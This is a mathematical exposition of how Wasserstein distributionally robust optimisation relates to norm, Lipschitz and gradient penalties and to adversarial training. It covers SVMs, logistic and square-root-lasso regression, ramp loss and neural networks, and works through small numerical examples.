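The SVM satisfies the definition, and the proof again uses a bound on ‖w‖. With K = 450 cells, 10,000 points and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.25, which is not very informative. K can also grow exponentially with the dimension.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, call this dependence on K one of the main disadvantages of the approach. A known lower bound rules out any improvement for the worst distribution, but they improved the bound for more typical data by counting only the cells that contain training points. The new bound depends on K itself only through its logarithm. If 100,000 points in ten dimensions occupy just 50 of the 2 × 10¹⁵ cells, the original square root is above 100,000, while the corresponding term in the new bound is about 0.38. This makes the robustness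 account more credible for data that cluster tightly, but it does not help when the data spread over many cells.

Xu and Mannor also argued that robustness is necessary for generalisation as well as sufficient. They proved that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", which means that on a set of test samples whose probability tends to one, the average loss exceeds the training loss by at most an amount that tends to zero. This condition is very close to the definition of generalisation and no longer mentions small movements of the data, so it hardly explains why an algorithm generalises. The stronger property, which uses cells, is not necessary. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that an algorithm without this property may still produce a model that generalises well.

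For independent data from a single distribution, robustness may explain why SVMs generalise, but the proof does not show that it is a better explanation than its rivals. The robustness argument has an advantage when the test data come from a different source, such as readings from a cheaper sensor or messages that a spammer has reworded to get past a filter. If each test point is a training point with the same label and a moved input, and the movements have a total length of at most c, then the total hinge loss on the test data is at most the total training loss plus c‖w‖. This bound holds for any set of classifiers and does not require independent sampling. Standard complexity bounds do not apply here because they assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

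## Wasserstein balls: when the worst-case loss is exactly a regularised loss

In the SVM theorem, whole training points move within a shared budget, and the data must be non-separable. A Wasserstein ball also sets a budget for movement, but it applies to probability mass, so part of a training point's mass can move far while the rest stays in place. With this extra freedom, the worst-case hinge and logistic losses equal their penalised versions for every dataset. Whether this also holds for other losses depends on their shape and on how the ball measures distance.

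### Strong duality

Let z stand for an input together with its label, zᵢ for the i-th training pair and ℓ(z) for the loss of a fixed model at z. Let c(z, zᵢ) be the cost of moving one unit of mass from zᵢ to z. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r around the training data, strong duality states that

sup over Q with W(Q, Pₙ) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γr + (1/n) Σᵢ sup over z of [ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, zᵢ)] }

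The right side replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, γ, and a separate search over z for each training point.

The number γ is the penalty per unit of transport. The inner supremum is the largest value of the loss minus the transport penalty, taken over all points to which the mass at zᵢ could move. It is never below ℓ(zᵢ), because leaving the mass in place incurs no penalty. The term γr is the penalty for using the whole transport budget r. Increasing γ makes this term larger but keeps the mass closer to zᵢ.

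Half of the equality, known as weak duality, has a short proof and needs almost no assumptions. For any Q in the ball, some transport plan turns Pₙ into Q at an average cost of at most r. The expected loss under Q is the average of ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, zᵢ) over the plan, plus γ times the plan's average cost. The first part is at most the average of the inner suprema, and the second is at most γr. The right side is therefore an upper bound for every γ, not just the best one.

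Equality at the best γ requires conditions on the loss and the cost. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) compares earlier versions of this result. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) proved equality for losses that are a maximum of concave functions, such as the hinge loss, when the cost is a norm and the data space is convex. Blanchet and Murthy (2019) proved it under much weaker conditions. The loss must take the higher value at any jump, the cost must take the lower value at any jump, and the cost must be zero only when a point does not move.

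The formula above is for the type-1 distance, which uses the plain average cost. For the type-p distance, which uses p-th powers of the cost, the dual has c(z, zᵢ)ᵖ in place of c(z, zᵢ) and rᵖ in place of r.

### From the dual to a penalty

Suppose that labels cannot change, the inputs range over the whole space, the cost is the distance ‖x − xᵢ‖, and the loss is convex in the input with Lipschitz constant L. The inner supremum then has only two possible values.

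If γ is at least L, moving away from zᵢ cannot increase the penalised loss, because each unit of distance adds at most L to the loss and γ to the penalty. The supremum is therefore ℓ(zᵢ), and the dual objective is the average loss plus γr.

If γ is below L, the supremum is infinite. By the definition of L, there are two inputs a and b such that the loss rises from a to b at a rate above γ. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so the loss keeps rising at least that fast beyond b. As an input moves further in this direction, its loss minus γ times its distance from any fixed starting point therefore grows without limit.

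The best price is therefore γ = L, and

sup over Q with W(Q, Pₙ) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(z)] = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ) + rL

The hinge and logistic losses have Lipschitz constant 1 in the margin, so for a linear classifier L = ‖w‖∗ for either label and the penalty is r‖w‖∗. In the two-point example with inputs 0.5 and 2, w = 1 and r = 0.5, the dual objective is infinite for γ < 1 and equals 0.25 + 0.5γ for γ ≥ 1. Its minimum is 0.75, which matches the upper bound from the Lipschitz argument.

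### Splitting the mass of a separable pair

The derivation did not assume that the data are non-separable. The points 3 (label +1) and −3 (label −1) show why, again with w = 1 and b = 0. Both margins are 3, so both hinge losses are zero. When whole points moved, the shared budget of 0.5 (an average movement of r = 0.25) added no loss.

Now move only a fraction q of the total mass, taken from the point at 3, towards the negative side. The budget allows a distance of r/q. The margin of the moved mass falls to 3 − r/q, and once r/q exceeds 2 its hinge loss is r/q − 2. Its contribution to the average loss is q(r/q − 2) = r − 2q. For r = 0.25:

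| Fraction of mass moved | Distance | Hinge loss after the move | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the whole point) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 23 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 248 | 0.248 |

As q shrinks, the average loss tends to 0.25, which is r‖w‖. It falls short of 0.25 by 2q because reducing the margin from 3 to 1 adds no loss. The worst-case loss of 0.25 is a supremum that no distribution in the ball attains.

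Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, give the same construction for any linear classifier whose loss has a bounded slope. They also compare it with the older problem of moving whole points, whose worst case is never larger. The two worst cases are equal if, for every w, some training point already lies where the loss is steepest. For the hinge loss, this means that the training data are not separable.

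The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), never meets that condition, because its slope approaches 1 in magnitude only as the margin goes to minus infinity. For example, a single training point with margin 0, w = 1 and r = 1 has a loss of 0.69. Moving the whole point by 1 raises the loss by 0.62, but moving a tenth of its mass by 10 raises the average loss by 0.93, and moving a hundredth by 100 raises it by 0.99. Regularised logistic regression is therefore exactly equivalent to the distributionally robust problem, where a point's mass can be split, but only approximately equivalent to the problem where points must move whole.

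On well-separated data, the distributions whose loss approaches the penalised loss contain a very rare and very distant outlier, which is an unrealistic model of sensor noise or a gradual change in a population. The penalised loss is still an upper bound on the loss under milder shifts of the same average size, but it can be far above the actual loss.

### The price of changing a label

So far, labels have stayed fixed. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues allow them to change at a price κ, with the cost

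c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ if y ≠ y′, and ‖x − x′‖ otherwise

For a linear classifier with margins mᵢ, inputs that range over the whole space and a convex loss ℓ(m) whose steepest slope is 1, duality turns the training problem into

min over w and λ ≥ ‖w‖∗ of λr + (1/n) Σᵢ max( ℓ(mᵢ), ℓ(−mᵢ) − κλ )

Here λ is the penalty per unit of transport. Changing a label reverses the sign of the margin and counts as κ units of transport, so it incurs a penalty of κλ. At each point, the worst case either keeps the label or changes it, whichever gives the larger loss after subtracting the penalty. With infinite κ, labels cannot change, the best λ is ‖w‖∗, and the problem is ordinary norm regularisation. With finite κ, the problem is still convex, and standard solvers can handle it for the hinge and logistic losses.

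In the separable pair, changing a label turns a margin of 3 into −3 and raises the hinge loss from 0 to 4. This adds 4/κ to the loss per unit of budget, while moving the input adds at most 1. For κ above 4, label changes make no difference and the worst-case loss stays at 0.25. For κ = 1, the budget of 0.25 is enough to change a quarter of the labels, and the worst-case loss is 1. Changing a label raises the loss most at the points that the classifier gets right by the widest margin, so a finite κ discourages large margins on correct predictions as well as small ones.

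Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues criticise standard regularisation because a norm penalty that corresponds to infinite κ guards against errors in the inputs but treats every recorded label as exact, which is rarely reasonable. The same applies in regression. For a loss whose steepest slope is 1, the penalty is r‖w‖∗ when only the inputs can move, and r‖(w, −1)‖∗ when the targets can move too and one norm measures both. For Euclidean distance, the second penalty is r√(‖w‖² + 1), which El Ghaoui and Lebret found for least squares when the targets shared the error budget.

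Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tested finite values of κ on pairs of similar handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection. In each of 100 trials they trained on 500 random images and tested on about 12,000 others. With linear classifiers and a distance based on the largest change in any pixel, κ = 0.25 gave the best test accuracy at every radius. Good accuracy also extended over a wider range of radii than with infinite κ, which should make the radius easier to tune. They then used kernels and chose all parameters by cross-validation on the training images. The average percentages of correct classifications were:

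| Digits | Polynomial kernel, κ infinite | Polynomial kernel, κ tuned | Gaussian kernel, κ infinite | Gaussian kernel, κ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| 3 and 8 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| 4 and 9 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.9 |

The gains are clear for the polynomial kernel on the two harder pairs. With the Gaussian kernel they are 0.1 or 0.2 points, no larger than the standard deviation between trials. The tuned method includes infinite κ among its options, so it has one more parameter to fit than the standard SVM. The experiment shows that a finite κ can improve ordinary generalisation from small samples, but it does not measure performance under a shift because the training and test images come from the same collection.

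### Bounded inputs

Many inputs have natural limits. For example, pixel intensities lie in a fixed interval, and a blood concentration cannot be negative. If the ball contains only distributions on the permitted inputs, probability mass can no longer move arbitrarily far, and the worst-case loss may fall below the penalised loss.

If the inputs of the separable pair must stay between −3 and 3, the most harmful move takes mass from one end of the interval to the other, a distance of 6, where its hinge loss is 4. This increases the loss by 4/6 per unit of transport, so the worst-case loss with r = 0.25 is about 0.167 instead of 0.25. It rises towards 0.25 as the interval widens. The limits don't change the worst-case loss if enough mass has a margin of 1 or less and room to move in the harmful direction, because each unit of its movement adds the full ‖w‖∗.

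When the inputs are bounded, the hinge-loss problem no longer reduces to a plain norm penalty, but it is still a convex program of moderate size. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive this program for any input region described by linear or similar convex constraints; it needs extra variables for each training point. They report that logistic regression with bounded inputs is intractable in general, although Luo and Mehrotra developed a decomposition algorithm that works well for it.

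### Squared loss and the square-root lasso

The squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, and its worst-case expectation over a type-1 ball of any positive radius r is infinite. Moving a fraction q of the mass by a distance r/q increases the squared residual there by roughly (r/q)²‖w‖∗². The expected loss therefore rises by roughly r²‖w‖∗²/q, which grows without limit as q shrinks. A type-2 ball prevents this because it limits the average squared distance that the mass moves.

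Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that for linear regression with fixed targets and a type-2 ball of radius r,

sup over Q of E_Q[(y − w·x)²] = ( √((1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²) + r‖w‖∗ )²

(They write the budget as δ = r², so their penalty strength is √δ.) The worst-case root-mean-square error is the ordinary error plus a norm penalty. If distance is the largest change in any feature, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights and the training problem is the square-root lasso, an existing method that differs from the lasso in taking the square root of the average loss. Statisticians like it because the right penalty strength does not depend on the noise level of the data, as Chu and colleagues note.

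The formula follows from duality in two steps. Let eᵢ be the residual of point i and s = ‖w‖∗. Moving the input by a distance t can increase the size of the residual by at most st, so the inner supremum is the largest value of (|eᵢ| + st)² − γt² over t. It is infinite for γ < s². For γ > s², the best distance is t = s|eᵢ|/(γ − s²), and the supremum is

γeᵢ²/(γ − s²)

The remaining problem is to minimise γr² + γM/(γ − s²) over γ, where M is the average of the eᵢ². The minimum is (√M + rs)², attained at γ = s² + s√M/r.

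At this γ, each point moves by r|eᵢ|/√M, in proportion to its residual, as it did under the worst error matrix in robust least squares. With Euclidean distance, the two results are the same apart from a factor of √n. In the earlier example with residuals 3 and 0 and ‖w‖ = 2, the root-mean-square error is 3/√2, the radius is 0.5/√2 and the worst-case root-mean-square error is 4/√2. Mass does not need to split here, because moving each point whole already attains the worst-case loss.

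*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, a review by Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), describes a further restriction on the ball that replaces the plain norm with the squared norm of ridge regression. The mass from each training point can spread out, but its mean must stay at that point. The cross term in the squared residual then vanishes, as it does in Bertsimas and Ma's average over errors, and the worst case is M + r²‖w‖∗².

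### Classification error and the ramp loss

The hinge and logistic losses are substitutes for the error rate, which is usually what matters. The error rate is the average of the zero-one loss, which is 1 if the margin is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. This loss jumps at zero, so it has no Lipschitz constant, but strong duality still applies. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, used duality to find the worst-case error rate over a type-1 ball with fixed labels.

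A misclassified point already has the largest possible loss, so its mass stays put. A correctly classified point lies at a distance dᵢ = mᵢ/‖w‖∗ from the decision boundary, and moving its mass there gains 1 at a price of γdᵢ. With dᵢ = 0 for misclassified points, the worst-case error rate is

min over γ of γr + (1/n) Σᵢ max(1 − γdᵢ, 0)

The predictions of a linear classifier do not change if one multiplies w and b by the same positive number. Ho-Nguyen and Wright therefore choose the scale at which ‖w‖∗ = γ. At this scale γdᵢ is simply the margin of a correctly classified point, and minimising over γ becomes part of the training problem:

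min over w and b of r‖w‖∗ + (1/n) Σᵢ ramp(mᵢ)

The ramp loss equals 1 for margins of zero or less, 1 − m for margins between 0 and 1, and 0 for larger margins. It is the hinge loss capped at 1. The size of w does not affect the error rate, but here it determines how heavily transport is penalised.

In the three-point example (1 with label +1, −1 with label −1 and −2 with label +1), the classifier with w = 1 and b = 0 misclassifies one of the three points. With r = 0.1, a tenth of the mass can move by 1 to reach the boundary, so the worst-case error rate is 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433. The regularised ramp loss at w = 1 has the same value. Moving the misclassified point from −2 to −12 would raise its hinge loss from 3 to 13 but leave its ramp loss at 1.

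Let d be the largest distance for which some classifier attains the lowest possible training error and keeps every correctly classified point at least d from the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved that if r < d/n, the solutions of the robust problem are exactly the classifiers that meet both conditions, and the worst-case error rate is the training error plus r/d. For the separable pair, d = 3, so a radius of 0.25 gives a worst-case error rate of about 0.083. If each point instead has its own allowance, smaller than d, any classifier that keeps the points at least that far from the boundary has zero worst-case error on separable data, so the objective does not favour a wider gap. At larger radii, the distributional problem maximises the average distance to misclassification over the closest fraction of the points, where that fraction equals the optimal worst-case error rate.

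The cap makes the objective non-convex. Mixed-integer programming can solve the problem exactly but scales poorly, so Ho-Nguyen and Wright smoothed the ramp and used standard descent methods. On synthetic separable data with enough points, all 20 random starts led to the same solution. They also proved that, for spherically symmetric data with a linear boundary, the problem has only one stationary point.

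They then compared the ramp and hinge losses on 10,000 synthetic training points in ten dimensions. They reversed the labels of about 5, 10 or 15% of the points and moved those points further from the true boundary. As this share grew, the test error of the hinge-loss classifier rose sharply, while that of the ramp-loss classifier changed much less. This fits the shape of the losses, since a distant mislabelled point can dominate the average hinge loss but not the average ramp loss. The review by Blanchet and colleagues distinguishes contamination of the training data, which classical robust statistics tries to undo, from changes after the model is chosen, which DRO guards against. The experiment mainly concerns contamination, because it corrupted the training labels and tested on clean data, so it is weaker evidence for protection against shifts after training.

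### Exactly which losses reduce to a penalty

The results so far give sufficient conditions for equality. In *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, Huang, Li and Mao (2026) found necessary and sufficient conditions for the worst-case loss to equal the average loss plus r times the Lipschitz constant for every starting distribution and every radius.

On an unbounded space, a convex loss needs only a finite Lipschitz constant for its worst case over a type-1 ball to equal the regularised loss exactly. Convexity matters only for how the loss behaves far away. The equality also holds for a non-convex loss if its Lipschitz constant is finite and its long-run slope in some directions comes arbitrarily close to that constant, because a small share of the mass can always be moved to where the slope is steepest.

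For types above 1, long journeys are too expensive for this. The loss must offer its steepest slope everywhere. From every input x and for every distance t, some move of length t must raise the loss by exactly L·t. Huang and colleagues show that a convex loss has this property only if it has the form

ℓ(x) = max over i of (L·βᵢ·x + bᵢ), with ‖βᵢ‖∗ = 1 for every i

The loss must be a maximum of linear pieces that are all equally steep. The absolute error |y − w·x| meets this condition, since its two pieces have slopes w and −w. The logistic loss does not, because its slope varies, and neither does the hinge loss, because one of its pieces is flat.

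The separable pair shows how large the gap can be for the hinge loss. With a type-2 ball, moving a fraction q of the mass by a distance t uses qt² of a budget of r², so t is at most r/√q. At that distance, the average loss is q(r/√q − 2) = r√q − 2q. This is largest at q = r²/16, where the moved mass travels a distance of 4 and the worst-case loss is r²/8. For r = 0.25, the worst-case loss is about 0.008, compared with a penalty of 0.25. The norm penalty is still an upper bound, because a type-2 ball lies inside the type-1 ball of the same radius, but here it is 32 times the worst-case loss.

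Equality can still hold for a type-2 ball on particular data. The three-point example has margins of 1, 1 and −2, so moving every point by r raises every loss by r, and the penalty is exact. In general, when w is not zero, the type-2 equality for the hinge loss requires every margin to be at most 1. The type-1 problem needed only one such margin in its whole-point version and none in its distributional version.

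Huang and colleagues restore the equality for all data by summarising the losses with the p-th root of their average p-th power, which for p = 2 is the root-mean-square loss. For a non-negative convex loss and a type-p ball with p > 1, the worst case of this summary equals its ordinary value plus rL for every distribution and radius if and only if the loss is the positive part of a maximum of equally steep linear pieces. Taking the positive part allows one flat piece at zero, so the hinge loss qualifies. In the separable pair, moving a fraction q of the probability mass by r/√q gives a root-mean-square hinge loss of r − 2√q, which tends to r as q shrinks to 0. An SVM that minimises the root-mean-square hinge loss plus r‖w‖∗ therefore exactly solves a type-2 problem, as the square-root lasso does in regression.

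Huang and colleagues also treat classification with fixed labels and separate two steps. The first reduces a worst case over inputs with thousands of features to a problem about one number per point, the margin. This always works for a linear classifier, because the distributions of the margin that a type-p ball can produce are exactly those within a distance r‖w‖∗ of the training margins. The second step turns the one-dimensional problem into a penalty, and for the average hinge loss it fails when p exceeds 1. With Euclidean distance, the first step works for every distribution and radius only when the scores are linear or constant. With distances that add up absolute changes in the features, it also works for some nonlinear scores.

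### Bounds when the equality fails

When the conditions for equality fail, a penalty can still bound the worst case. Chu and colleagues write the loss as ψ(z)ᵖ, where ψ is non-negative if p is above 1, and compare the worst-case loss over a type-p ball with

( ((1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ))^(1/p) + L·r )ᵖ

With p = 1 this is the average loss plus a Lipschitz penalty. With p = 2 it gives the square-root lasso if ψ is the absolute residual, and the squared hinge loss with its penalty if ψ is the hinge loss. Chu and colleagues prove that the expression is an upper bound whenever ψ has what they call a weak Lipschitz property. They also derive a lower bound and give conditions for the upper bound to be exact.

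The upper bound is much easier to compute than the dual. Evaluating the dual objective at a single γ requires solving a maximisation problem for every training point, which can be hard for a complicated loss. The bound needs only the training loss and the constant L. The proofs are elementary and construct distributions close to the worst case directly, without using strong duality. They also allow transport costs that are not true distances, such as one that ignores changes in some features.

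The constant L can depend on the training set. Mass always starts at a training point, so L only needs to bound how fast ψ rises from those points, not between any two points. In the separable pair with inputs between −3 and 3, the hinge loss has an ordinary Lipschitz constant of 1, which gives a bound of 0.25. From either training point, however, the loss rises by at most 4 over a distance of 6, so L can be 2/3. This gives a bound of 0.167, the exact worst case for the bounded problem.

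## Neural networks: gradient penalties and adversarial training as approximations

For a convex loss, the type-1 worst case equals the Lipschitz-penalised loss because a small share of the probability mass can move far in the direction where the loss rises fastest. A neural network's loss is not convex in its input. It may be steepest only in a small region and flatter beyond it, in which case moving mass through that region increases the loss by less per unit of distance than the Lipschitz constant implies.

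The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin, is a one-dimensional example. This smooth stand-in for the error rate falls from 1 to 0 as the margin grows, and its steepest slope, of magnitude 1/4, occurs only at margin 0. With weight w = 1 and a single training point at 2, labelled +1, the loss is 0.119. Because the loss stays below 1, no shift can raise it by more than 0.881, but the Lipschitz penalty r/4 exceeds that for every radius r above about 3.5.

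### How far the penalty can overshoot

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, bounded the gap between the two quantities. Their bound uses the convex envelope of the loss, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. Write ℓ for the loss, ℓ̄ for its envelope, L(·) for a Lipschitz constant in the input, and A for the average of ℓ − ℓ̄ over the training points. If L(ℓ) is finite and labels cannot change, their Theorem 1 states that the penalised loss, which is the average loss plus r·L(ℓ), exceeds the type-1 worst-case loss by at least zero and at most

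r·L(ℓ) − max(r·L(ℓ̄) − A, 0)

The lower limit of zero follows from the Lipschitz argument, which does not require convexity. The upper limit follows from applying the convex case to the envelope ℓ̄. Since ℓ is never below ℓ̄, its worst case is at least the worst case of ℓ̄. Because ℓ̄ is convex, its worst case equals its average plus r·L(ℓ̄), and its average is the average of ℓ minus A. The worst case of ℓ is also at least the average of ℓ, which accounts for the maximum with zero. If ℓ is convex, it equals its envelope and the gap is zero.

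For example, let the loss be |x| plus a triangular ripple that rises from 0 to 0.1 and falls back with slopes of 1 and −1, reaching zero at every multiple of 0.2. The loss has Lipschitz constant 2, because its slope reaches 2 where the ripple and |x| rise together. The envelope is |x|, with constant 1. For a training point at x = 1 and r = 0.5, the penalty is 1, and by the theorem the true increase is between 0.5 and 1. The true increase is 0.6, which the adversary attains by moving the point to 1.5, where the ripple peaks.

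The theorem is much less informative for the sigmoid loss. The envelope of any bounded loss on an unbounded space is flat, so the bound on the gap equals the whole penalty. Cranko and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight over all distributions on a region where the loss attains its maximum. But the distribution in their proof puts all its mass at that maximum, where no shift can increase the loss, so we can infer little from the result about an ordinary training set.

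The lower limit of zero is the useful part for certification, because the penalised loss remains a valid upper bound on the type-1 worst case even when the loss is not convex. Any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can replace L(ℓ).

### Why a network's Lipschitz constant is hard to compute

Cranko and colleagues note that computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. For example, a network of ReLU units, each of which outputs max(a, 0) for its input a, is linear on each region of the input space where the same units are active. Its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope across these regions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

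An easily computed upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the norms of its layers' weight matrices. It can be very loose, because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as possible and that all units are active together. For example, a network that adds two hidden units, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), computes |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of its two weight matrices has norm √2, so the bound is 2. Ten such blocks in sequence still compute |x|, but the bound grows to 1,024.

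Cranko and colleagues trained kernel classifiers, using kernels such as the Gaussian, while limiting the gradient at randomly sampled inputs. They showed that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to control the Lipschitz constant to within ε with high probability. The training problem stays convex.

### Adversarial training is distributionally robust

The type-infinity Wasserstein distance is the smallest d for which some transport plan moves no mass further than d. In a ball of radius r under this distance, all the mass from training point xᵢ must stay within r of xᵢ. Its expected loss is then at most the largest loss in that neighbourhood, and moving the whole point to the worst place attains this maximum. Therefore

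sup over Q with W∞(Q, Pₙ) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(x, y)] = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The right side is the adversarial training objective. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) state this equality as part of their duality lemma in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*. The equality does not require convexity, so adversarial training of a network is exactly a DRO problem.

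The average distance that mass travels is never more than the largest distance, so the type-infinity ball lies inside the type-1 ball of the same radius. This gives the chain

adversarial loss ≤ type-1 worst-case loss ≤ average loss + r·L(ℓ)

For balls of intermediate types, the worst-case loss falls in between, since it can only decrease as the type increases. Cranko and colleagues also considered an adversary that can give each input a different allowance as long as the allowances average at most r. The loss this adversary can cause never exceeds the type-1 worst case, and equals it if the loss is continuous and the data distribution lies in a compact region and has no point masses. A training set consists of point masses, so the type-1 worst case can be larger, as it was for the points at 3 and −3, where a point's mass could split.

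A Lipschitz bound certifies both the adversarial loss and the type-1 loss, but a low adversarial loss does not limit the type-1 loss. Adversarial training of a network gives only a lower bound on the adversarial loss, because the gradient method may not find the perturbations that attain the inner maximum.

Cranko and colleagues compared the adversarial loss with the Lipschitz-penalised loss on 100 Gaussian-kernel classifiers, with kernels centred on MNIST images and random coefficients. They estimated the adversarial loss with a gradient attack and found that the two losses were close. This is encouraging for smooth kernel functions, but the classifiers were not trained, and none was a deep network.

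### Penalising the input gradient

For small radii, the gradient of the loss at the training points can replace the Lipschitz constant. Here the gradient is with respect to the input, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Let gᵢ be its dual norm at training point i. If that point moves a short distance tᵢ in the most harmful direction, its loss rises by about gᵢtᵢ. In a type-p ball, the adversary therefore approximately solves

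max of (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢtᵢ subject to ((1/n) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ r

By Hölder's inequality, the maximum is r times ((1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Gao and colleagues used this argument to prove that

worst-case loss = average loss + r·((1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ^q)^(1/q) + an error that vanishes faster than r

The type of ball determines how the gradients combine. Suppose two training points have gradient norms 1 and 3. The type-infinity penalty uses their average, 2. The type-2 penalty uses their root mean square, about 2.24, because the adversary moves the second point three times as far as the first. The type-1 penalty uses the maximum, 3.

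For types above 1, the theorem requires a differentiable loss whose gradient changes by at most h·‖δ‖^κ when the input moves by δ, for some exponent κ between 0 and 1. The factor h may vary between inputs, but a suitable power of it must have a finite average, and p must be at least κ + 1. The error is then of order r^(κ+1), which becomes r² if the gradient is Lipschitz, since κ is then 1. ReLU networks violate the gradient condition at inputs where units switch on or off, but networks with smooth activations can satisfy it.

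The type-1 case requires a Lipschitz loss and data with a continuous density, and the result holds only as the sample grows. Some training points eventually fall near where the loss is steepest, so the largest gradient among them approaches the Lipschitz constant. On a fixed training set, the gradient penalty can be much too small at every radius.

The single training point with the sigmoid loss illustrates both kinds of error. The table shows how much the loss increases from its original value of 0.119. The gradient penalty uses the slope at the training point, which is 0.105.

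| Radius | Gradient penalty | Adversarial increase | Type-1 increase | Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0105 | 0.0109 | 0.0204 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.381 | 0.408 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 1.0 |

At radius 0.1, the gradient penalty is within 4% of the adversarial increase. Doubling the radius to 0.2 roughly quadruples the error, from 0.0004 to 0.0016. At radius 2, the penalty is 45% too low because the perturbed point reaches the steep part of the loss curve. For a misclassified point with margin −1, the penalty at radius 2 is too high, at 0.393 against an adversarial increase of 0.222, because the loss is already levelling off. The gradient penalty therefore approximates the adversarial increase but does not give a certified bound on it.

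The type-1 increase at radius 0.1 is nearly twice the gradient penalty. The adversary moves about 3.4% of the mass a distance of 2.9, past the steep part, and gains 0.204 per unit of transport. Shrinking the radius does not reduce this ratio, because the adversary can move less mass the same distance.

### Tighter bounds and recent uses

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, looks for an upper bound that is less conservative than the Lipschitz penalty. For each distance t, let Δ(t) be the largest increase in loss from any training point to an input within t of it. The least concave majorant of Δ is the smallest concave function that is never below Δ, and its value at r is an upper bound on the type-1 increase. For a single training point this bound is exact. In the table's example, the majorant starts as a straight line of slope 0.204 that just touches the curve of Δ, and this line gives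 the type-1 figures at radii 0.1 and 2. The bound holds even for losses that are neither differentiable nor Lipschitz.

Computing Δ for a network is a hard maximisation problem, so Chu relaxes it to a score calculated layer by layer, including for attention and normalisation layers. In a regression experiment on real data, the score gave tighter bounds than Lipschitz constants and was more informative than gradient estimates.

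Adding terms for curvature also turns the gradient estimate into a bound. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bound the worst-case loss by the average loss plus penalties on higher derivatives. In one dimension this is similar to Taylor's theorem. The second derivative of the sigmoid loss never exceeds 0.096, so at radius 2 the adversarial increase is at most 0.210 + ½ × 0.096 × 2², or about 0.40. This is above the true increase of 0.381 and below the Lipschitz penalty of 0.5. At radius 4 the same formula gives 1.19, a looser bound than the Lipschitz penalty. For a deep network, the curvature over the whole input space is again hard to bound.

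Other recent work uses the gradient penalty directly because it is easy to add to a training loss. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) replaces a type-2 objective for language-model alignment with the ordinary loss plus the radius times the root mean square of the gradient norms. The radius shrinks like 1/√n and the error like 1/n. This scaling suits uncertainty from a finite sample but gives no assurance against a shift that stays fixed as n grows. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) starts from the same expansion but designs the gradient penalty from chosen scenarios instead of using the one implied by a particular Wasserstein ball.

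### Linear models: a penalty inside the loss

For linear models the inner maximum of adversarial training has an exact formula. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove it for general convex losses. In classification, the worst perturbation of size r lowers every margin by r‖w‖∗, so the adversarial hinge loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ max(1 − mᵢ + r‖w‖∗, 0)

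A norm-penalised classifier has r‖w‖∗ outside the maximum. The penalised loss is larger by

(1/n) Σᵢ min(r‖w‖∗, max(mᵢ − 1, 0))

A point with margin 1 or less contributes nothing to the difference between the penalised and adversarial losses, while a point with margin above 1 + r‖w‖∗ contributes the full penalty. For example, with margins of 0.5, 1.2 and 3, ‖w‖∗ = 1 and r = 0.5, the average hinge loss is 0.17, the adversarial loss is 0.43 and the penalised loss is 0.67. Once every margin exceeds 1 + r‖w‖∗, adversarial training no longer changes the weights, whereas a norm penalty continues to shrink them.

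In regression with residuals eᵢ, the adversarial squared loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + r‖w‖∗)² = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ² + 2r‖w‖∗·(1/n) Σᵢ |eᵢ| + r²‖w‖∗²

This is the type-2 formula behind the square-root lasso, except that the average absolute residual replaces the root mean square in the middle term. That term weakens as the fit improves, and only the squared norm remains as the residuals approach zero.

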